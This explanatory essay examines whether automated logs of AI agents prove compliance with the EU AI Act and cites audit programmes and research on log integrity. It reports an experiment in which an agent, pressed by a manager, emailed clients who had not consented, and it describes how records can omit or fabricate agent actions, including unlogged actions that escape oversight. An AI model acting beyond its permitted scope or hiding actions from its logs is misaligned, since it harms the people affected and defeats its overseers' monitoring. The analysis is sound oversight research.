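# Log counts as evidence of AI compliance: what they prove and what they leave open

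## What automated evidence reports contain and what the law asks for

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what happens in a computer system, with one entry for each event, such as a tool call, an approval or an error. Engineers keep logs mainly to find faults. AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through other software, can fill logs quickly. Since the European Union adopted its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), several developers have offered tools that turn these logs into automated evidence reports, which are compliance documents linked to the clauses of a law or standard.

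Some of these reports use a count of recorded events to support a much broader claim, such as that a company manages the risks of its system or that people remain in control of it. A count is easy to produce and check, but the claim it is meant to support may be about something else. Auditors, statisticians and safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed.

Agent Forensics' *EU AI Act Compliance*, a documentation page for a tool that records the actions of AI agents, includes a sample of the notes that close each report. According to the notes, the report "supports" the requirements of Article 14 on human oversight, and all of the agent's decision points have been recorded. The sample also lists 15 events in total, 4 decision points, 1 error or incident, 1 "prompt drift" (a change in the agent's instructions), 2 "context injections" (outside data placed before the model),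 and 1 guardrail check passed with 0 blocked. The itemised figures add up to nine, and the other six events are presumably tool calls and exchanges with the language model, which the tool also stores. The sample includes no count of human actions.

### From a line of code to a clause of law

Making such a report takes little work. The agent's developer creates a recorder for a session and attaches it to the framework that runs the agent. The recorder then stores each step the framework passes to it as an entry with a time and a type. For some kinds of event, the developer writes the call to the recorder by hand. At the end, a function counts the session's entries by type and writes the counts to a text file or PDF.

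Automated evidence reports rely on a mapping from records to legal clauses, and tools differ in where they put it. In the simplest design, each event carries a clause label and the software counts the labels. The Agent Forensics documentation shows no label on individual events. It makes the link to Article 14 in one sentence of the closing notes, supported by tables that pair features of the tool with paragraphs of the Act. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, the guide to a similar function in software that coordinates AI agents, describes a more elaborate product. It is an archive of four files: the events, a catalogue of activity counts, a manifest with the event count and cryptographic fingerprints of the other files, and a "clause map" that assigns each file to a part of Article 12. In both designs the counting is mechanical, but the mapping is a developer's legal opinion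 about which records bear on which clause. That opinion is usually unsigned, and the developer formed it in advance, without knowing the system that would later produce the records.

A third tool, from AIR Blackbox, scores articles of the law directly. The sample on the vendor's page, *EU AI Act enforcement*, comes from a scan of a software project. It gives Article 9, on risk management, a "PASS" with 4 out of 4 and Article 12, on record-keeping, a "FAIL" with 1 out of 4. The tool counts checks on a project instead of events in a log, but like the other two, it links a tally to an article of law.

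The contents of a count depend on what the code sends. The draft European standard on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines an event as a change of state or of circumstances, and a note extends the term to an expected change that does not occur. A review that should have taken place but did not is therefore also an event. A recorder that logs only what the agent's framework reports will miss it, unless a developer has written code to detect the absence. The sample's second note, that all decision points have been recorded, therefore needs evidence from outside the log, and the documentation describes no step that compares the recorded decisions with those the agent made.

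In the documentation's guardrail example, the developer calls a function with an intent (refund a customer's order), an action (process the refund), the value "True" for whether the action is allowed, and a reason, "Refund amount within auto-approval limit ($100)". A rule that someone wrote earlier allowed this refund, and no person approved it. A report on this session would show one check passed and none blocked. The sample has the same figures, though the documentation does not connect the two. Someone reading "1 passed" in notes about human oversight could easily mistake it for a person's decision.

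The example also records a decision that something else has already made, since the value "True" comes from elsewhere in the program. One table in Agent Forensics describes guardrail checkpoints as recording decisions to allow or block, and another describes them as enforcing the approval of actions. The example code fits the first description.

Auditors would call the $100 limit a control, meaning a measure to prevent, detect or correct a harm or a breach of rules. They examine a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would achieve its purpose if it worked as described, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it did work as described over a period. Suppose the purpose of the limit is to stop fraud. A customer who asks for $90 ten times gets $900 even if the limit works every time, so the design is poor unless another control adds up refunds per customer. The log contains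 no evidence of this flaw, because the flaw is in the rule. The log is at least relevant to operating effectiveness, since it can show the limit being applied, but the sample has only one pass and no entry in which a guardrail stopped anything.

In auditing, assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. It requires a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, an assessor could test the claim that "an employee can reverse any refund within an hour" by trying to do it. It is much harder to think of a finding that would refute the statement that a report "supports" Article 14.

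### The oversight article and the tool's version of it

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Agent Forensics has a table for these five points, but its list does not match the one in Article 14.

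| Point of Article 14(4) | What the Act requires overseers to be able to do | The requirement in the tool's table | The feature offered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies | Understand capabilities and limitations | Reports of every decision, tool call and failure |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output (automation bias) | Monitor operation and detect anomalies | Automatic sorting of failures into six patterns |
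| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Interpret outputs correctly | A decision chain with the reasoning behind each output |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Decide not to use or override | Guardrail checkpoints that record allow and block decisions |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Intervene or interrupt | Real-time detection of changed instructions |

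The tool's table splits the Act's point (a) in two and lists the second half as point (b), which leaves out automation bias. This may be a simple mistake, but it removes the only one of the five points that concerns the overseer's own habits of mind. Experiments on human review have studied those habits, but a log of the agent's behaviour contains little evidence of them.

The entries for (d) and (e) are weaker than they look. Point (d) is about a person's power to refuse or reverse, and an automatic rule that allows or blocks a refund gives nobody that power. Point (e) requires a means of stopping the system. An alert might prompt someone to stop it, provided that the alert arrives in time and a stop button exists. However, the page lists as a limitation that the tool analyses events after the fact rather than in real time, which is hard to reconcile with the "real-time" detection in the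 table. For point (c), the value of the recorded reasoning depends largely on its source. In the documentation's example of a context injection, the "reasoning" is a phrase that the developer typed into the code.

Agent Forensics acknowledges much of this. It states on the page that the tool provides no legal certification or compliance attestation, does not determine whether a system counts as high-risk, and does not replace a risk management system, though it "feeds into one". The tool offers traceability, which the project's front page says owners need in order to find out what led an agent to buy the wrong thing or leak data. That is a good reason to keep a log. The same front page also promotes the reports for compliance with the Act and warns of fines up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Those are the Act's ceilings for prohibited practices. The general ceilings for breaches of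 the duties on high-risk systems are €15 million or 3%.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The customer-service agent in the Agent Forensics example, which refunds orders, would probably belong to neither group. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally.

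Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks that may arise in intended use and foreseeable misuse, consider the results of later monitoring, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. A log can help with the monitoring. The tool's table for Article 9 also presents a severity label (high, medium or low) as the way to evaluate residual risk. But the label applies to failures that have happened in recorded sessions, whereas residual risk is what remains after the measures are in place, including harms that have not happened yet.

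Article 12 requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers for the logs under their control.

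Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support them, and to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use and to evaluate whether it still complies, so collecting data is not enough on its own.

Bernstein shows how these articles can be confused when software reduces them to labels. Its guide cites Article 12(3) for log retention and sets the period at ten years for high-risk systems. Article 12(3) actually lists the minimum contents of logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Articles 19 and 26 contain the retention rules for logs, with the six-month minimum, and the ten-year period comes from Article 18, which covers technical documentation and similar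 papers. Keeping logs for longer than the minimum may do no harm, although data protection law can limit it. A more serious problem, which the guide acknowledges, is that the archive does not flag substantial modifications, so the operator has to cover that part of Article 12 by other means. The guide nevertheless calls the archive the smallest artefact that satisfies the requirements.

Logging and oversight are separate duties because each can exist without the other. Logging happens automatically, while oversight depends on what a person knows and can do at the time. A company that keeps a perfect log of an agent that no employee ever watches or could stop has a problem under Article 14 and probably under Article 26. If it instead gives a trained operator a stop button but the system records nothing, the problem is under Article 12. The duties overlap because Article 12 requires logs that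 help a deployer monitor the system, and an overseer will often need those logs to understand an odd result.

The Act requires logs to identify people in one case, remote biometric identification. Article 12(3) requires these logs to record who verified the results, because Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. CEN's draft also has a clause for this. Other high-risk systems have no such requirement under Article 12, so their logs could comply with Article 12 without recording any human action.

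### Dates and standards

Two of the three tools' pages, those of Agent Forensics and AIR Blackbox, give an outdated start date of 2 August 2026 for the rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 9, 12, 14, 19 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not change the wording of those five articles.

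Article 72 is in a later chapter, which still applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them apply from the later dates, so it probably has little practical effect before then. The amendment also replaced a binding template for the monitoring plan with guidance, which the Commission is due to issue by 2 September 2027.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, if one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 and left unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 12 indefinitely. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply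 by 2 August 2030.

The legislators gave late standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a published European standard against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then presumed to conform to the requirements it covers.

So far the logging standards have not reached that point. The first standard published for the Act, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers and leaves logging, among other areas, to other standards. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for public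 enquiry on 28 May 2026, and CEN's listing for the draft gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. It may be published without a formal vote, under an exceptional procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The procedure allows this for drafts with a positive enquiry and holds comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the Commission then needed about three months, as it did for the quality management standard, providers of Annex III systems would have the presumption only a few months before their duties begin.

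The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities and an information model for logging in AI systems. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, it is designed for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European one ties it to the Act. In June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft, and the German standards body DIN still lists the European version as a final draft in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

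A separate standard for human oversight is in preparation. An earlier plan, which still appears in the Serbian standards institute's *prSRPS EN 18229* (ISS), put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single part. The drafters have since separated them. Oversight is now Part 3, and DIN (2026) invited public comments on it until 7 October 2026.

A tool such as Agent Forensics comes with a fixed set of event types. Under CEN's draft on logging, the provider instead uses the hazardous situations identified for the particular system to work out how much traceability it needs. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the logs have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version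 placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system with a badly designed refund limit can pass both checks.

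## The case for treating logs as compliance evidence

A log lets an outsider check specific statements about what a system did. If a company claims that its agent never paid a refund above $100 without approval, anyone with access to the log can look for such a refund. A written policy or a training certificate does not allow that kind of check. This is a better argument for logs than claiming that 15 recorded events prove human oversight.

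Logs are useful as compliance evidence partly because software writes the entries while the system runs, usually before anyone knows which day or customer a regulator will ask about. A policy document describes what managers want to happen, and a witness may have forgotten the details or have reasons to distort them. Logs can have gaps, and people can alter them, though tamper-evident designs make changes easier to detect.

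Logs can also cover every transaction, whereas an auditor traditionally tests a sample. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 refunds in a year and 20 of them break the company's rules. An auditor who draws 60 refunds at random has about an 89% chance of seeing none of the 20. A query over a complete log finds all of them, as long as the entries contain the fields the rule refers to. This is the idea behind continuous auditing, in which software tests transactions as they happen or soon afterwards. A second auditor can easily rerun the same query and should get the same answer.

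Finally, a log helps an investigator reconstruct a single decision. If a customer complains in June about a refund the agent refused in March, the entries may include the request, the agent's instructions at the time and the rule that applied. Without those entries, the company can explain only what the agent was supposed to do.

### An agent in a small firm

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) reports an experiment that both supports and limits this case. It is set at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month. An AI agent had to email quarterly performance updates to existing clients whom the firm had classified as professional investors and who had consented to direct marketing. In the main comparison, only 14 of the 415 invented contact records met all three conditions.

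While the agent worked, a simulated manager sent it six messages pressing for a larger audience, none of which gave permission to relax a condition. In 15 runs, the agent's standing instructions listed the three conditions. In another 15, the instructions stated only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. Voroshilov thinks many small firms set up such tools this way.

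With the vague instructions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In the worst run it reached 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible. With the conditions written down, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. (The abstract gives 2 of 15, which is the result for a milder version with three messages.)

The agent's searches are more relevant to the value of logs. In all 15 runs with written conditions, it searched the database at least once with a condition missing, and these searches returned up to 213 ineligible people. In 11 of those runs it then emailed none of them, so a reviewer who looked only at sent emails would have seen nothing wrong. In the other four, every email had the correct return and benchmark, but some went to ineligible people, which a reviewer reading messages one at a time would not see.

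In the firm Voroshilov imagines, the 219 ineligible contacts that the agent assembled and discarded "existed only in a transcript nobody retained". If a regulator asked what the agent had done last quarter, the firm could produce only a folder of sent emails. The software that ran the experiment, however, logged every tool call, which is the only reason Voroshilov could count the contacts. A firm that kept such a log could show a regulator the near misses and the times the agent refused its manager.

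The study then added four safeguards to the runs with vague instructions: a written purpose that the agent sees at every turn, limits on the search tool, a check before each email, and a ledger that records the authorised and actual scope of each step. With all four in place, the agent contacted no ineligible people in any run. Voroshilov reports that the ledger "had no effect on any outcome measure", but values it because it provides a record of compliance rather than just a claim.

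However, the experiment did not test the ledger on its own. Every arm with any safeguards included it, so no comparison shows the effect of adding or removing only the ledger. The statement rests instead on what a ledger does, which is to record steps without blocking any, and it is probably true. If so, a firm that adopted only the ledger would break the law about as often as before, but would have a good record of its violations. The rates may not carry over to other settings, since nearly all the runs used one model and one task. Voroshilov, who designed the safeguards, also has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

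### The State Department's risk scores

The agent had no reason to care about its ledger, but people may behave differently when a record affects how their managers see them. The US State Department tried using records this way on a large scale, starting in 2008.

A 2002 federal law required agencies to certify and accredit each information system every three years, which in practice meant writing long reports on the system's security controls. *More Security, Less Waste* (2010), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, records an October 2009 hearing at which John Streufert, then the department's chief information security officer, described the results. Over six years the department had spent $133 million on 95,000 pages about 150 major systems, or roughly $1,400 a page. Streufert complained that the reports gave a false sense of security because they were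 accurate when written but out of date within days.

The department added a scoring programme, which ran on an application called iPost. Scanning tools checked each computer for weaknesses, and each weakness added points. A missing critical patch added 10, for example, and an old password added 1 for every day past its limit. iPost averaged the points over the computers at each site, and the department then gave every site a monthly letter grade from A+ to F. When local staff fixed a weakness, its points disappeared.

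Streufert (2010) told a House subcommittee, in *Federal Information Security*, that the score had fallen by nearly 90% at overseas sites and by 89% at domestic sites in the year to July 2009. He also said in a conference talk that the cost of certification and accreditation had fallen by 62% (Route Fifty, 2009). Senator Tom Carper, who chaired the 2009 hearing, concluded that the department "can prove that they have better security" at a fraction of the earlier cost.

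This went further than Streufert's own claims. He told the conference that the department did not regard risk scoring as a silver bullet. The programme drew on a list of 20 critical controls and covered the 15 that software could check. The other five included incident response, data back-ups and red team exercises, in which friendly experts attack the system.

*Information Security* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that iPost scored only computers running Windows. The score left out the network's roughly 5,000 routers and switches, its firewalls and databases, physical security, and contingency planning. State Department officials explained that they had started with what their existing tools could measure. This was a reasonable way to begin, but it meant that the available data had determined which risks the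 score covered.

Even on Windows machines, coverage was patchy. Streufert had told Congress that the programme scanned every computer at least every 36 hours. The documentation GAO read set a seven-day schedule for vulnerability scans, and the department often missed it. GAO looked at 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010. Only 7% of the scans reached every Windows machine at the site, and 28% reached fewer than 40% of them. iPost reports also gave different totals for the number of machines being scored, from about 84,000 to 121,000.

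The designers counted missed scans as a risk and gave points for them. But a machine that had missed its vulnerability scans for 15 days received 5 points, half as many as for a single flaw of the highest severity. At least for the first few weeks, an unscanned machine could look safer than one with a known problem. The sample report from Agent Forensics contains nothing comparable to these points for missed scans.

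GAO also warned that a lower score did not necessarily mean a lower risk. The department curved scores for fairness, and it sometimes moved points from one unit to another when local staff could not fix a weakness. It could not show how far the points reflected the threats to its network. Streufert told Congress that malicious code attacks had risen by 47% since 2008, but that figure depends on the attackers' efforts as well as the department's defences, so it cannot show whether lower scores meant lower risk.

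Still, the scores probably led to real repairs. GAO surveyed 40 officials who used iPost. Of the 20 who had changed how they rolled out patches, 16 said that iPost had influenced them, and so did 17 of the 24 who had updated their directory of users and computers. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the fall in the score. Here a record changed behaviour, and the department had attached grades, rankings and warning letters to it.

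The State Department's chief financial officer objected to the criticism of the programme's scope, writing that covering every area of security was "impossible and impracticable", as quoted in Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). This is a fair defence of the programme, but it weakens Carper's reading of the score, because a measure that leaves out whole areas by design cannot prove that the department as a whole is more secure. GAO later found that State could not be sure its security controls worked as intended until it carried out the risk management activities that federal rules require.

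### FedRAMP 20x

The federal government now applies a similar idea to its suppliers. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US agencies, long relied on written descriptions of security controls. Teuscher (2025), an industry participant in the pilot of a new process, describes the old approach as manual and tied to a single point in time. The field report, *Automating the RMF*, argues that this approach could not keep pace with modern cloud software.

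The new process, FedRAMP 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a provider must achieve. In the first pilot, providers marked each indicator true, false or partial and attached the evidence. FedRAMP required the package in human-readable and machine-readable forms and required an independent assessor to verify it. In the second pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

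FedRAMP's current rules, *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), require a provider to show both that a security measure exists and that it works. Automated evidence reports often merge these two kinds of evidence. In the rules' example, the provider first confirms that it has configured its firewalls to block certain traffic, then confirms that they actually block it, for instance with figures on blocked and unblocked traffic. Under these rules, a count can therefore support a narrow claim about one measure.

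Assessors must examine the measures at a technical level, which can include reading the code, and may not just review documents or screenshots. Every class of certification except the entry-level one requires an independent assessment of every indicator at least once a year. A note to the rules adds that many services with effective automation can check most of their measures continually and don't need to use samples, which is very close to the argument for continuous auditing.

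This is probably the best official support for using machine-made records as evidence, but an assessor also inspects how the software produces them. FedRAMP (2026) reports in its review of the second pilot that assessors valued the collaboration but were unsure how deep and broad their tests should be. It also lists practices that made submissions faster to judge, including clearly defining what would make a check fail and having the assessor review the check's code. Without a clear definition of failure, a "true" in a machine-readable file conveys little more than a statement that a report "supports" Article 14.

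20x has now left the pilot stage. Applications opened in August for Class A, the entry level, and the higher Classes B and C, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) had announced in June. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity had received the first Class C certification under the full rules by 3 November. Class C roughly matches the old "moderate" level, the most common type on FedRAMP's marketplace. Seven products had Class A certifications, others held certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 had begun the process. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the older process on 11 June 2027 and will keep existing certifications of that kind active until at least the end of 2028. The first certifications under the full rules are only months old, so it is too early to know whether these services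 suffer fewer breaches than those that qualified through paperwork.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages for controlling AI agents, in April 2026. The central package is a policy engine that intercepts each action an agent attempts and checks it against written rules before it goes ahead. Unlike the refund entry in Agent Forensics, a log entry from this engine would come from the component that allowed or blocked the action, which makes it better evidence that the control operated.

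Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, contains little about which events the toolkit logs. It describes a compliance package that grades an agent's governance and maps it to the AI Act, the US health privacy law HIPAA, and SOC 2, an auditing framework for service companies. The package also collects evidence on ten AI agent risks listed by OWASP, a software security group. The post does not name any article of the AI Act, so readers have to infer from the features how much of the Act the toolkit covers.

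The policy engine could be one of the risk-reduction measures under Article 9, and the OWASP list is a useful starting point for identifying threats such as hijacked goals and misused tools. But Article 9 also covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that ranks job applicants could rank women below equally qualified men even if nobody attacked it and it misused no tool and broke no policy rule. The provider would have to identify that risk some other way.

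The toolkit is more useful for Article 12, because an engine that checks every action before it runs can record refused attempts as well as successful ones. It would miss any agent that developers have not connected to it. It might also miss a substantial modification, such as a new version of the underlying model, if the change happens outside the agent's own actions.

For Article 14, Microsoft lists a kill switch and approval workflows that can require several people to agree. These come closer than any report on past events could to giving people the power to stop a system and refuse its output. But Microsoft calls the kill switch "automated" when presenting it as the answer to rogue agents, while Article 14 is about what people can do. A deployer would still need staff who know when to use these features and have the authority to do so.

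Microsoft also claims that one package "ensures zero policy violations" while developers train agents by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good behaviour. That claim can only cover written policies. In the runs of Voroshilov's experiment with vague instructions, only the compliance officer knew the firm's conditions, and nobody had written them down. A policy engine with no rule about consent would have recorded no violations when the agent emailed 220 people.

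### Recorded is not the same as read

A log can be complete and accurate and still do no good because nobody reads it. In Verizon's annual reports on data breaches around 2010, its investigators complained that in many of their cases the victim's own logs contained signs of the attack that nobody had noticed. All of these organisations had been breached, so the cases do not show how often reading logs carefully prevented a breach elsewhere. They do show that an organisation can keep logs without monitoring them. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) treats the two as separate tasks, with one indicator covering the list of events to log and another requiring providers to continually review and audit the logs.

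The usual reply is that software can now read the logs. A program can check every entry against a rule within seconds, and language models can read free text, such as an agent's stated reasons, in volumes that no compliance team could manage. This largely answers the objection as Verizon's investigators would have put it, since the volume of logs is no longer a good excuse for ignoring them.

But the reply still assumes that the log contains the relevant events and that the software has something to compare them with. A reader who doesn't know that marketing requires consent will find nothing wrong with an email to someone who never gave it, and a program without that rule won't flag the email either. A language model might supply some of the missing rules from its own knowledge of the law. In one run of Voroshilov's study, the agent cited Hong Kong's privacy law when its instructions listed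 consent as a condition but mentioned no legislation. With the vague instructions, however, the same model emailed ineligible people in most runs, so a firm would be unwise to rely on that knowledge.

The analysis of the log also has to be right. Voroshilov openly describes two errors, both noticed and corrected. In one, a summary table left out a boundary that the study scored, so a breach that had occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. In the other, the analysis counted emails that a safeguard had blocked as sent, which reversed the result of a comparison. The events were in the log both times, and the mistakes were in the software that summarised them. A company that receives a clean report has little reason to look for such mistakes.

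Monitoring can also report failures that did not happen. At 6 of the 15 sites that GAO reviewed, iPost penalised many machines for missing scans that had taken place, because the results arrived late. Such false alarms take up staff time and lead people to ignore later alerts.

Someone also has to act on what the software finds. In GAO's survey, 31 of 40 State officials viewed iPost at least once a week. Under the department's rules, a site with a grade of C- or below for three months in a row should receive a warning letter. Between April 2009 and March 2010, the department sent letters to 62 of 483 sites. It had also recorded the low grades of six other sites that should have received a letter, but it did not send them one, and it failed to send at least one further warning to 33 of the 62.

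## The case for intact, complete and interpretable records

Anyone who acts on a log first has to believe it. The company under investigation usually wrote the log with its own software and kept it on its own servers. On one view, such a log becomes evidence only when an outsider can trust it without trusting the company, and can read the disputed fact from it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that a longer and more detailed log does nothing to meet this test. (The writer also promotes a tool for checking such records.)

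On this view, records must meet three conditions: nobody has changed the entries (integrity), no entry is missing (completeness), and the entries contain the information needed to answer the question (interpretability).

### Integrity

Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different string. In a chain, the software computes each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash. If H is the function, h₀ is an agreed starting value and + joins two pieces of text, a three-entry log of one refund looks like this:

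| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, customer requests $90 refund | h₁ = H(h₀ + entry 1) |
| 2 | 10:03, automatic rule allows refund | h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2) |
| 3 | 10:03, agent pays $90 | h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3) |

Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to "supervisor allows refund". An auditor who recomputes the hash gets a value that doesn't match the stored h₂. If the employee replaces h₂ as well, h₃ no longer matches, because it was computed from the original h₂. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every hash from the altered entry to the end, which is easy for anyone who can write to the whole log. The chain protects against that person only if someone else holds a copy of h₃.

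A digital signature makes forgery harder. The recorder signs h₃ with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign a new h₃. But the company that runs the recorder often controls the key, so it could sign a rewritten log.

Used properly, a chain and a signature prove that nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received the last hash. They don't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on aider, a coding tool. Its harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls, also writes the record of each run. The researchers added a hash chain and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification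 in all 28 runs.

### Receipts and the cost of waiting for the disk

A chain also cannot protect an entry that the machine loses before storing it. When a program saves data, the operating system normally keeps it in memory briefly before writing it to disk. If the machine crashes before the write, the agent may already have acted on a decision that left no record.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that deals with this by issuing signed receipts. When a program asks to proceed with a request, a policy engine decides whether to allow it. The prototype gives the decision a sequence number, adds it to the log and returns a receipt that identifies the request and the record. One field shows whether the record is durable. In "buffered" mode, the prototype does not wait for the disk and sets the field to "false". In the two synchronised modes, it waits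 until the operating system reports that the data is stored before issuing a receipt with the field set to "true". The recipient can keep the receipt and later challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

Beshane measured the overhead on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads. The policy check alone took a median of about 1 microsecond. A buffered receipt took 142 microseconds, and the prototype could issue about 27,000 a second. Waiting for the disk raised the median to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 a second. Extra workers did not help, because the prototype stores records one at a time to preserve their order. The median wait was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight.

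A delay of 16 milliseconds is small for an agent that spends seconds on each call to a language model. But a service that makes thousands of decisions a second would probably have to split its log or risk losing some records.

Beshane acknowledges that the receipts do not prove that the model or the policy code ran correctly, that someone who controls the signing key could show different histories to different people, and that a request that bypasses the policy engine leaves no receipt. An earlier paper on the system described a more ambitious design, but Beshane writes that the released prototype did not reproduce that paper's performance figures. The new version drops the old one's "dummy" cryptographic proof.

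*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a similar rule under failure. The study's decision service writes each decision to a hash chain before it answers, and withholds the decision if the write fails. Shaw ran it 70 times, nearly always with a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the chain. Shaw then changed one setting, so that the database confirmed entries before they had reached the disk. Five crashes removed from the record seven decisions that clients had already received, and all the chains still passed verification.

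The same study shows that an intact log can give the wrong number of actions. In the main runs, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) arrived after a two-second deadline. By then, a client set to refuse when it gets no answer would have abandoned the action, but the chain would still contain the decision to allow it. In a separate test with a slow service, the client and the service each recorded the same 65 calls.

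### Completeness

If someone deletes entry 3 and its hash from the refund log, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that its own audit log has the same weakness, because removing entries from the end of a valid chain leaves a valid chain. The verifier therefore needs the last hash and the number of entries from an outside source. Bernstein's evidence pack includes an event count in its manifest, but a company could replace the manifest along with the log without detection unless an outsider already had a copy.

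Sequence numbers and end markers make some gaps easy to see. Suppose the recorder numbers the three entries and closes the session with a marker that gives their total. If entry 2 disappears, the numbers jump from 1 to 3. If entry 3 disappears, the total is wrong, and if the marker disappears too, the session is left unclosed. The forum post recommends treating any such gap as a failed check, because a tired reader may scroll past a warning. A crash would also leave a session without a marker, so a missing marker doesn't prove tampering. And someone with the signing key could renumber the entries and sign them again.

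None of this helps detect an action that never reached the recorder. If the agent pays a second refund through a connection the recorder does not cover, the payment gets no number, and the log still runs from 1 to 3 and ends correctly.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated both kinds of loss on recorded agent sessions. When individual records went missing at random, the 95% interval estimated from gaps in the numbering contained the true number of actions in 94% of simulations. When one action in 20 bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the interval contained the true number in 0.2% of simulations.

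*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better signatures cannot reveal actions left out of a log. Suppose an agent either sends two emails, both with approval, or sends those two and a third without approval, which it leaves out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in the second case, and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong in the first. The only safe verdict is that the log is not enough to determine whether every email had approval.

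Refuting such a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One email with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals is enough to refute it. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email.

An auditor can get that evidence from a second record that neither the agent nor its operators write. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a signed agent log lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can find the gap by comparing the two records, but still needs to find out who sent the email.

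Dai and colleagues kept a second record of this kind while running an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the harness's own records looked orderly but lacked tool calls that the model had made. For example, when a reply contained several calls, the harness rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

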